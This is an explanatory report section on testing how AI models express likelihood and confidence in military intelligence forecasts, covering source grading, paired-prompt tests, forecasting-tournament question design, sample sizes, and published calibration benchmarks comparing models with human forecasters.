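Under NATO doctrine, the two grades "must be considered independently of each other" (quoted in Icard, 2024, *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*). A habitual liar's report is graded E1 if three other people have confirmed it, and an excellent source may pass on an implausible rumor or a planted report. Neither grade measures the likelihood of a future event, so a report that the brigade has loaded its trucks can be graded 1 while the withdrawal is only "likely".

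The grades F and 6 are easy to misread because they come last in their lists. They mean that the grader has no basis for judgment, not that the source or report is worse than an E or a 5. In data that Icard reviews, professionals gave F and 6 probabilities between those for the favorable and unfavorable grades. A model that gives less weight to an F source than to an E source has probably misread F as the lowest reliability grade.

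### Equal likelihood, unequal confidence

Suppose two analysts both put the chance that a brigade under bombardment will withdraw at 60%. One has evidence equivalent to 100 past cases, in which 60 brigades withdrew and 40 held. The other has evidence equivalent to 5 cases, with 3 withdrawals. Then news arrives that another brigade in the same position has held its ground. The estimates become

$$\frac{60}{101} \approx 59.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{6} = 50\%$$

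An estimate $p$ based on $n$ cases falls by $p/(n+1)$ after one contrary case and rises by $(1-p)/(n+1)$ after one supporting case. Because a new case moves the estimate less when $n$ is larger, an analyst with 100 cases has good reason to claim more confidence than one with fewer, even if both began with the same likelihood.

Scoring the original forecasts against the outcome would not reveal this difference, because both analysts get a squared error of 0.16 if the brigade withdraws and 0.36 if it stays. A commander who has to act immediately should also treat the two estimates alike. But one who can wait a day has more reason to do so when the estimate rests on 5 cases, because the next report could change the decision.

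Evaluators can test analytic confidence by measuring how far judgments move when new evidence arrives. Judgments labeled "high confidence" should move less than those labeled "low confidence". The evaluator collects judgments with similar likelihoods, adds the same kind of new case to each prompt, and compares the average movement for each label. If one contrary case lowers an estimate $p$ by $d$, the estimate moved as if it rested on $n = p/d - 1$ earlier cases. For example, if a model labels a 60% estimate "high confidence" and the estimate drops to 50% after one contrary case, it moved as if it rested on only 5 cases.

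The new evidence has to concern the general pattern, as another brigade's behavior does, because evidence about the particular brigade can properly move both estimates by the same amount. For example, an intercepted message might be half as likely to appear if the brigade is about to leave as if it is staying. That message would halve the odds of withdrawal from 1.5 to 0.75, so both estimates would fall from 60% to 43%. Decisive evidence, such as an authentic order to hold the position, should move even a high-confidence judgment a long way. Evaluators should include a few such cases, because a model that ignored all new evidence would otherwise appear to be steady for good reason.

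Models can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models to see how outside evidence changed their answers. A rational reasoner who receives new evidence still gives its previous belief full weight, which is 1 on the paper's scale. In arithmetic tests, all nine models measured gave their previous beliefs too little weight, between 0.20 and 0.65. They were also easier to persuade of answers they already leaned toward. The results are a good reason to compare confidence labels within one model and at matched starting likelihoods, although the trials did not involve military judgments.

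### A paired-prompt procedure

To test how a model uses source information, an evaluator can write pairs of prompts that are identical except for one detail. Each prompt contains a claim, for instance that a brigade will withdraw across a river within 72 hours, and asks for a percentage and a confidence level. The evaluator runs each prompt in a new session, so that the model cannot see its earlier answer, and repeats it several times to average out random variation. Sources should be unnamed or invented, because a model's existing views of a real source could override the grade in the prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, have built-in views of how credible particular news outlets are.

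The source grade comes first. Changing a supporting report from D3 to B3 should raise both the likelihood of withdrawal and the confidence level. Letter grades can test only the direction of the change, because they have no official probabilities. To test its size, the evaluator can replace the letter with a track record. Suppose the chance of withdrawal without the report is 50% and the source is right equally often whether brigades leave or stay. If a source with accuracy $r$ reports a withdrawal, the odds become

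$$\frac{P(\text{withdraws})}{P(\text{stays})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If an event starts at a 50% likelihood, a report of it from a source that is right 7 times in 8 raises the likelihood to 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. The likelihood stays at 50% if the source is right only 4 times in 8, because its reports are no better than coin flips.

Adding a second, independent source with the same 7-in-8 record multiplies the odds by 7 again, which raises the likelihood to 98%. If the second report only repeats the first, the likelihood should stay at 87.5%. A credibility rating of 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the report, so a prompt that adds such a source but leaves the rating at 3 is inconsistent.

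Giving the model the underlying reports is better than giving it other people's confidence labels. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, asked whether two "middle confidence" warnings of the same threat should raise or lower the recipient's confidence, and found no clear answer. The warnings are reassuring if both people started out alarmed and became less so, but not if they started out doubtful and became worried. The labels do not show which happened, or whether both people were looking at the same data.

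Varying the source and the number of reports is not enough to separate the scales, because good corroboration should raise both likelihood and confidence. The table therefore includes two changes that should affect them differently.

| Change to the prompt | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the grade of a source that reports a withdrawal | rises | rises |
| Add an independent source that agrees | rises | rises |
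| Add a report that copies the existing one | no change | no change |
| Replace a record of 3 withdrawals in 5 cases with 60 in 100 | little or no change | rises |
| Ask whether the brigade will stay, not whether it will withdraw | 100% minus the original | no change |

A model that uses "confidence" as another word for likelihood will contradict itself when the question is reversed. It will report high confidence in an 80% chance that the brigade withdraws and low confidence in a 20% chance that it stays, although these are the same judgment from the same evidence. It may also raise a 60% estimate when the record grows from 5 cases to 100 with the same base rate. An evaluator can test whether a model confuses reliability with likelihood by having the source deny the event. If a source says that no attack is coming, a higher reliability grade should lower the estimated probability of an attack,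 but a model that associates "reliable" with "likely" may raise it. Confidence labels are also uninformative if the model attaches "moderate confidence" to every answer.

The confidence statement should also include a reason that the evaluator can test. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, warns that a generated assessment can be labeled "moderate confidence" without any record of why. It proposes a field for the type of evidence, its completeness, and the factor or gap most responsible for the level. If a model's stated reason is the lack of a second source, the evaluator can supply one and see whether confidence rises. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably didn't determine the level.

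### Whether models use what they know about sources

The closest published experiment suggests that models often recognize the better source without using that information in their answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the main comparison, two sources supported opposite answers, and one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports while the other had been right in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how far the model's choices shifted, from 0 points if the records made no difference to 100 if the model always switched sides.

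When asked directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, did so 99.5% of the time. Swapping the records shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 6.3 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by 100, but did not shift Qwen3.8-27B's. A test that only asked which source was more reliable would have passed all four models and missed these differences.

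GPT-5.4 almost ignored track records, but its answers shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or a shared one. GPT-6 Sol's answers shifted by only 0.7 points in that design but by 42.3 in another, which compared two speakers relaying one observation with two relaying separate observations. One test format is therefore not enough to establish that a model handles corroboration well. The order of the reports also shifted answers, by as much as 43.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B, so evaluators should shuffle it.

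The experiment recorded choices, not probabilities or confidence levels, so it provides limited evidence about calibration. If the two reports differ only in their sources' track records, and those records are taken at face value, the source with the 7-in-8 record has an 87.5% probability of being right. A well-calibrated model would choose that source every time and score 100 points, but so would a model that was wrongly certain. The paired prompts above require a percentage so that the evaluator can tell these models apart.

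Zhang and colleagues also found that prompts could change how some models used source records. The prompts restated the relevant facts, organized them by source, and added a rule for weighing evidence. The effect of swapping records rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 65.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, and most of the increase came from the rule. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. An agency could easily add such a rule to its own prompts, but would have to check that the rule works on the model it uses.

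### What the Multisource AI Scorecard Table measures

Intelligence and homeland security officials have already adapted ICD 203 for judging AI systems. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes the resulting scorecard, which rates a system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, including sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of information from judgment, analysis of alternatives, and accuracy. The ratings can expose gaps. For example, a tool that matched chat messages to vehicles in video got 0 for analysis of alternatives because it offered none, although the paper treats this as acceptable for real-time reporting.

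The scorecard gives uncertainty a single rating, so it cannot show that a system expresses likelihood well and confidence badly. The rating also doesn't require comparing the system's judgments with outcomes. In the paper's notional example scorecards, the chat-matching tool scored 2 for uncertainty because it provided site details and clarified terms in the chat. WATCHMAN, a tool for analyzing large document collections, also scored 2 because it included machine uncertainty and let people enter their own. The accuracy standard calls for absolute probabilities such as "likely" instead of relative ones such as "more likely", but a system could meet it even if its "very likely" judgments came true only half the time. An evaluator could keep the scorecard as a checklist and add the hit rate for each estimative term and the results of the paired prompts.

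An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019), came closer to separating the scales. It suggested a template in which one sentence gives the probability of a result and its sources, and the next says "We have D% confidence in this judgment." But readers can easily mistake a confidence percentage for a second likelihood. According to the National Intelligence University, the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 trial of percentages avoided this problem by using letters for confidence in the source material.

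### If human analysts confuse the scales too

One objection to these tests is that they hold models to a standard trained people do not meet. A 1968 study that Icard reviews examined 695 Admiralty ratings by US Army intelligence personnel in field exercises. The letter and number matched in rank, as in A1 or C3, in 87% of the ratings, and 75% of all ratings were B2. In a 1975 study, 37 officers assigned probabilities to the grades, and 35 of them gave the report's credibility about three times as much weight as the source's reliability.

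Reliable sources should produce more true reports than unreliable ones, so some matching is to be expected and these results do not prove that the officers were confused. Still, three-quarters at B2 looks more like a habit than an assessment. The weight people give each grade also depends on the question. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to rate information with conflicting grades. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favored the item with the better source. When asked how likely it was to be accurate, they favored the more credible item in one comparison and showed no clear preference in two. The wording of a paired prompt should therefore stay fixed, and analysts used as a benchmark should get the same wording as the model.

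The human evidence counts against requiring a model to treat the scales as completely unrelated. The National Intelligence University describes an analyst who says that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in the judgment, and it calls the combination nonsensical. Thin evidence rarely justifies near certainty. Suppose an analyst estimating the chance of a withdrawal starts from even odds, counted as one imaginary case with a withdrawal and one without. Five withdrawals in five real cases raise the estimate to 6 in 7, or 86%, and it takes 18 in a row to reach 95%. A model that never combines "almost certain" with "low confidence" may therefore be reasoning correctly.

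Comparing a model with analysts on the same prompts would show whether using the model makes current practice worse. But matching analysts is too low a standard for errors that are clear even while people disagree about what "high confidence" means. One such error is raising analytic confidence because of a copied report, which adds no new evidence. Another is giving a different level of analytic confidence when the question is whether a brigade will stay instead of whether it will leave, since the evidence is the same.

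## Building a question set on the model of forecasting tournaments

To count how often a model's "very likely" judgments come true, evaluators need a large set of questions with checkable answers. Organizers of forecasting tournaments have worked out how to build one. The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university-led teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which called its most accurate members superforecasters.

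Every question had a deadline and a written rule for deciding the outcome, which kept forecasters from reinterpreting failed forecasts as correct. Forecasters could revise their probabilities while a question was open, and the organizers averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for the first 10 days of a 30-day question, then 90% for the other 20, and the event happens. The score is $(10 \times 0.16 + 20 \times 0.01)/30 = 0.06$. A forecaster who stayed at 60% throughout would get a worse score, 0.16. Daily scoring therefore rewards people for reaching the right answer while a commander can still use it.

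Thirty daily forecasts of one event count as only one test. When measuring calibration, the evaluator should take a single forecast from each question, such as the one made 14 days before the deadline.

### From a vague question to a scorable one

If a commander asks, "Is the enemy getting ready to pull back?", a model might answer "probably", and two reviewers could later disagree about whether that answer was right. The evaluator can fix the question's defects one at a time.

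1. "Getting ready" describes an intention, which nobody may ever be able to confirm. Ask about something visible: "Will the 12th Brigade withdraw?"
2. A brigade can thin out its line or leave a rearguard. Say how much movement counts: "Will at least two of the 12th Brigade's three battalions withdraw north of the river?"
3. Without a deadline, the answer can stay "not yet" forever. A position at a fixed moment is the easiest thing to check: "Will at least two of the three battalions be north of the river at 18:00 UTC on March 14?"
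4. Name the evidence and the judges: "Two analysts who have not seen the forecasts will decide, using imagery and unit reports received by March 21."
5. Settle the awkward cases in advance. A battalion that has been destroyed does not count as north of the river. If the analysts cannot locate enough battalions to decide, the question is void.

The prompt then asks for the probability that the answer is yes. Before using the question, the evaluator can write a few imaginary accounts of March 14 and have two people apply the rules to each. If they disagree, the rules need more work.

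Intelligence reports rarely contain judgments this precise. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked six years of forecasts from one strategic intelligence unit and found that about 20% of those with numeric probabilities had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly. An evaluator who discards such cases should report how many there were. The discarded cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because outcomes that nobody can establish tend to come from the most confused parts of a war.

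Making the question precise also narrows it. The commander wanted to know about the enemy's plans, but the finished question covers only one visible sign of them. Several questions about different signs (fuel depots, bridging equipment, artillery) cover more of the original concern, although their outcomes will tend to be correlated.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

An evaluator can ask about future events or past ones. The answers to questions about future events cannot leak into a model's training data, because nobody knows them yet. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites this as the reason ForecastBench, a public benchmark that continually adds new questions, carries no risk of training contamination. But waiting for the answers delays the results. ForecastBench waits 50 days after a system is submitted before ranking it on the main leaderboard, while the Pentagon wants new models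 in use within 30 days of release.

Questions about past events can yield hundreds of results in an afternoon, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. Telling the model to ignore them does not work. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to act as if they had not seen an outcome. Evaluators usually address this by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. Developers often give only the month of the cutoff, so leaving a margin is prudent. Evaluators can also plot accuracy against the date of the outcome. A sharp drop just after the cutoff suggests that the model's earlier answers came from its training data.

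Leakage can also come from the person writing the questions. Someone who knows that a bridge collapsed in May is more likely to ask about that bridge. Questions about the past should therefore come from documents written at the time, such as a list of what headquarters staff wanted to know that week.

Web access creates another leak, because search engines sometimes misdate articles. A sealed information set, in which every model gets the same folder of dated reports and nothing else, prevents this. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built such folders in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* for the first days of the 2026 Middle East war, which began after the training cutoffs of the five models they tested. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and gave the models only news published before each one, from 158 articles for the first moment to 1,787 for the last.

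Even this safeguard may have let later information through. At the time point dated February 28, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on March 3. The model may have mistaken speculation for fact, but a news page that the publisher updated after posting it would have the same effect, so an evaluator should save each page on the day it appears.

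The folder should also leave out other people's forecasts if the aim is to test the model's own judgment. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows entrants the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that by August 11, 2026, 442 of its 527 entrants had scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none had beaten it once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Any evaluation that includes such prices therefore needs a baseline that simply copies them.

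The answers to classified questions are less likely to be in a commercial model's training data, and the questions concern matters that analysts actually work on. But few people are allowed to read them, outsiders cannot check the results, and the model has to run on a network cleared for the material. Scoring can also be circular when the only evidence of what happened comes from the same stream of reporting that the model used for its forecast. A compromise is to write classified questions about events that will become public, such as an offensive or a missile test, and resolve them with public evidence.

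The evaluator must also choose a time horizon. Questions that resolve soon produce results quickly, but a model's performance on them may be a poor guide to its performance over longer periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could separate events from non-events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasting skill can therefore fade at very different rates, so a model that is well calibrated at one week must be tested separately at six months. Evaluators should test the horizons that planners need and report the results for each one separately.

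Neither the model's developer nor the office that bought it should judge how each question resolved, because both have an interest in the score. Two people who have not seen the forecasts can each apply the written rules separately, and a third can settle disagreements. The published results should include how often the first two disagreed.

### How many questions are enough

If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error of that fraction, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

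$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model is calibrated at 80% confidence, the standard error of its observed accuracy is 4 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.3 with 300, so tripling the number of questions cuts the error by less than half. The observed accuracy will usually fall within about two standard errors of 80% by chance, so 100 questions can distinguish 80% from 70% but not from 75%.

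Only the questions to which the model assigns a probability of about 80% count toward the estimate of its calibration at that level. If 300 questions are spread evenly over ten confidence levels, each level has 30, and the standard error at 80% is 7.3 percentage points. An evaluator who cares most about high-confidence forecasts, as a planner should, therefore needs more questions in total than if all of them counted toward the estimate.

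Questions about the same crisis are not independent, which makes matters worse. A standard formula from survey sampling shows by how much. If each crisis supplies $m$ questions, and the outcomes within a crisis have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 300 questions, 10 from each of 30 crises, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 81, and the standard error at 80% rises from 2.3 points to 4.4. Li and colleagues asked 42 questions about one war. At the same correlation, these would be worth about three. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the lesson holds for any substantial correlation: ten questions on each of thirty crises provide far better evidence than three hundred on one.

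Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in a model's score without knowing how strongly questions about the same crisis are correlated. They can repeatedly draw random samples of whole crises from the question set, with repeats allowed, and see how much the score varies between samples. To compare two models, they should ask both the same questions and average the difference in score on each, because a hard question will usually worsen both models' scores.

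### How accurate human analysts have been

A model's score is more informative when compared with the scores of the people it would assist. Mandel and Barnes provide the best benchmark for intelligence work. They studied 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011, in which analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. A typical forecast gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war in the next six months. Subject-matter experts then determined what had happened.

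The analysts did very well. Their Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. Using Murphy's split, the score breaks down as

$$\underbrace{0.016}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{0.182}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{0.240}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} = 0.074$$

The miscalibration that did occur was mostly underconfidence. On average, the outcomes that the analysts favored happened about 8 percentage points more often than they had forecast. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those more important to policymakers. Difficult questions usually produce overconfidence, so Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were following a professional norm of caution. They also argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence, because overconfident analysts present error-prone forecasts as near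 certainties.

The analysts may have succeeded partly because their questions were easier, since they chose what to forecast and could leave out anything too uncertain to predict. Leaving unclear cases out of the scoring does not explain the result, however. The Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave ambiguous outcomes partial values of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In a separate check, they treated words such as "could" and "might" as 50% forecasts, and the score was 0.097.

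These figures come from a single unit, so they should not serve as a pass mark for a model that answers other questions. A fair comparison gives analysts and models the same questions and the same reports on the same day. The study does show that intelligence forecasts can avoid overconfidence. Replacing a slightly underconfident analyst's draft with a model's overconfident one could make the intelligence product worse, even if the model is right as often.

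### KalshiBench and how scoring can go wrong

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) presents one of the clearest tests of calibration on future events. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, takes questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Nel gave five models 300 of these questions, all resolved in October and November 2025, and told each model to be calibrated.

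| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

All five models were overconfident. Nel also reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. About 40% of the events happened, so answering 40% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.24. Claude scored 0.227, and the other models scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

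But the last column and the other four Brier scores are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a yes or no, and then the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its chosen answer, so a "no" with 90% confidence was scored as a 90% chance of "yes". This would explain why, for answers given with at least 90% confidence, one table in the paper has GPT-5.2 right 34% of the time and another has it wrong only 28% of the time. The two tables disagree even more about DeepSeek, and less about Kimi and Qwen.

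The paper's published averages are enough to rescore the models approximately, with each number treated as confidence in the chosen answer. GPT-5.2's Brier score then falls from 0.433 to about 0.25, slightly worse than the base rate, and DeepSeek's falls from 0.339 to about 0.22, which is better than the base rate. The finding that only one model did better than the base rate may therefore be a result of the prompt. The conclusion that extended reasoning ruined GPT-5.2's calibration may be too, since the gap between its confidence and accuracy was 14.8 points, smaller than Qwen's. The finding of overconfidence still holds, because the gap column compares confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy.

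Military evaluators could easily repeat this mistake. They can avoid it by asking only for the probability of the event, without a separate yes-or-no answer. They should also include a few nearly impossible events, to which any model that understands the instructions will assign a probability near zero.

With 300 questions, even a correctly calculated ECE tends to overstate miscalibration. Chance leaves some gap between confidence and accuracy in every group, and ECE adds up the gaps regardless of direction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 300 answers across the confidence scale as Claude did would get an ECE of about 0.06, so Claude's 0.120 overstates its miscalibration.

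### A war as the test set

The Middle East study is closer to military intelligence work. Li and colleagues asked each model to analyze questions such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether the United States could deploy ground forces, and to give a probability for each. Two researchers read every answer and extracted the final probability by hand.

The score was 1 minus the average absolute gap between probability and outcome, so higher is better and answering 50% to every question earns 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic shocks, at 0.79, and worse on the widening of the war and on political signaling, both at 0.67. They averaged only 0.55 on the questions asked after nine countries had become involved.

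This score rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly says 70% can expect

$$1-(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.58$$

while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, but it could still have been the best calibrated of the five. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive estimates can inflate the score, and they do not present the study as a benchmark.

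The wording of the questions also falls short of tournament standards. "Could these attacks lead to significant volatility in global oil prices?" sets no threshold for "significant", and the answer to a "could" question is almost always yes. The researchers counted an event as not having happened if it had not occurred by the time they wrote, and they allowed at least a week for each question. It is plausible that the models have difficulty with escalation and political signaling, but these numbers are too weak to establish that or to measure overconfidence.

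### The latest contests between models and people

The models in both studies are now out of date, and forecasting systems have improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Nine months earlier, superforecasters still led the benchmark with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model listed (lower is better).

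"Indistinguishable" means that the data cannot rule out equal skill, which is a weaker finding than showing that skill is equal. The institute also compared the new systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, using a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasting for fall 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the IARPA project, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of machines. *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although teams do better than individuals. It also argues that the questions favor machines. ForecastBench generates many of them automatically from data series such as share prices, and even the questions from prediction markets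 include ones like whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record.

The objection about data series is sound, whatever the motive. The Forecasting Research Institute says that models may have an advantage on such questions because they can look up large amounts of data and work out base rates. It points out that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. But entrants could see the market prices for these, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* gives another reason for caution. It tested several leading systems on 400 past ForecastBench questions, and only its own method significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or the historical rate and no language model.

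Metaculus has better evidence on the complaint that the human baseline is outdated. Its writers compose the questions by hand, and its professional forecasters answer them during the same season as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Neither the summer gap nor the change since spring was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The 2026 results no longer support the claim in Good Judgment's reply that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin".

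On September 5, 2026, an AI also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. A single cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals, because luck plays a large part in who finishes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The forecaster thinks AI agents now perform almost as well as humans, but are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

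The best systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on public questions. A high leaderboard rank doesn't show that a system is well calibrated, because an overconfident system can still rank high if it is good at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Evaluators who borrow a tournament's questions should therefore compute the calibration error themselves.

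The winning systems also differ from what most military users have. Cassi's system searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. An officer who types a question into GenAI.mil gets one answer from one model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems. The evaluation should therefore test the product that military users will have, with the same search tools and settings.

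### How far public questions stand in for military ones

Forecasting benchmarks can have little overlap with military and intelligence questions. Of the 300 questions in KalshiBench, 83 were about sports and 47 about entertainment, while only 6 were in the "world" category. Claude Opus 4.5 got 3 of those 6 right, but six questions are too few to judge its accuracy. ForecastBench includes questions generated from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. These are the closest to military forecasting on any major leaderboard, but a model can do fairly well on them by extrapolating from past counts of violence.

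Public forecasting platforms favor questions that news reports or databases can settle. Intelligence officers often ask about things that an adversary is trying to hide and for which there is no market price or long data series. Warning questions are also difficult because they concern rare events. Good calibration on elections and interest rates is therefore a reason to test a model on military questions, but it can't replace that testing.

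To measure how well public results transfer to military questions, an evaluator can give the same models several hundred public questions and about 100 military ones with similar deadlines and base rates. If the models are about equally overconfident on both sets, public results can help screen new releases while the military set slowly grows. With 100 independent military questions, however, a difference of less than about 10 points between the two sets could easily be chance.

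Some defense benchmarks cannot measure calibration because they record choices without probabilities. The CSIS benchmark on critical foreign policy decisions presents models with crisis scenarios and records which response they choose. This can reveal that one model favors escalation more than another, which a commander should know. But the models state no probabilities, and the scenarios are hypothetical, so there are no real outcomes to check a forecast against. A model that picks a blockade with 51% confidence gets the same result as one that picks it with 99% confidence. Adding a forecast to each choice, such as the chance that the adversary will back down within a week, would reveal how certain the model is, but testing whether that certainty is justified would still require real events.

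Planning questions are harder to use because many are conditional. "If we cross at the northern ford tonight, will the brigade counterattack within 48 hours?" is void if the commander chooses another route. The crossings that take place are also a biased sample, since commanders prefer routes where they expect less resistance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new measurement. Until those results are available, evaluators should score conditional forecasts separately. They can also use field exercises to try more than one option against the same opposing force, though its commander may react differently from a real enemy.

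## Obtaining a confidence figure when the evaluator has only API access

Once a question has a deadline and written rules, an evaluator with only API access has at most three ways to get a probability from the model. The evaluator can read the token probabilities if the provider returns them, ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give widely different results for the same question, so the choice of method can determine whether a model looks overconfident.

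### Token probabilities

Take the earlier question of whether the 12th Brigade's battalions will be north of the river on March 14. The evaluator tells the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" and asks the API for the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the likeliest first tokens. A log probability $\ell$ converts to a probability of $e^{\ell}$. If the API returns −0.36 for "Yes" and −1.61 for "No", these convert to about 70% and 20%. The other 10% belongs to tokens such as "The" or "Based". Dividing by the total for the two permitted answers gives

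$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.20} \approx 78\%$$

"Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so the evaluator should add up such variants before dividing.

The resulting 78% is how likely the model is to write "Yes" at that point, and rewording the prompt can change it even when the evidence stays the same. In one example from Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), the prompt described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and left the model to complete a sentence about the color of a marble drawn blindly. GPT-4o put 99.7% on red. GPT-4o-mini depended heavily on word order. When purple came before white in a prompt, it gave purple nearly all the probability, regardless of how many marbles of each color there were. None of the six models in the original experiment came closer to the true odds than a baseline that assigned probabilities at random.

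The experiment shows that a token probability can be a poor substitute for asking a model about the odds. It does not prove that the models cannot work out the odds, because a person finishing the test sentence would also have to pick a color. Evaluators who use token probabilities should swap the order of the options and average the results.

Written reasoning causes a different problem. If a model writes "therefore the answer is Yes" before giving its final answer, the final "Yes" will have a probability near 100% because it repeats the line above. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered a plan to score token probabilities against correct answers, but concluded that the reasoning in their prompts had biased the figures. They still published a comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models, in which stated confidence was usually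 slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

### Which services return them

OpenAI's API accepts requests for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, but its reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Kensho found that most of OpenAI's reasoning models return no token probabilities, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them only with reasoning effort set to "none". In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In mid-2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is)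 as unsupported for reasoning models on Azure. Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, reported an error with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the error occurred in an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so it is not evidence about Google's own interface.

| Model and host | Token probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | top 5 tokens | Michael and colleagues |
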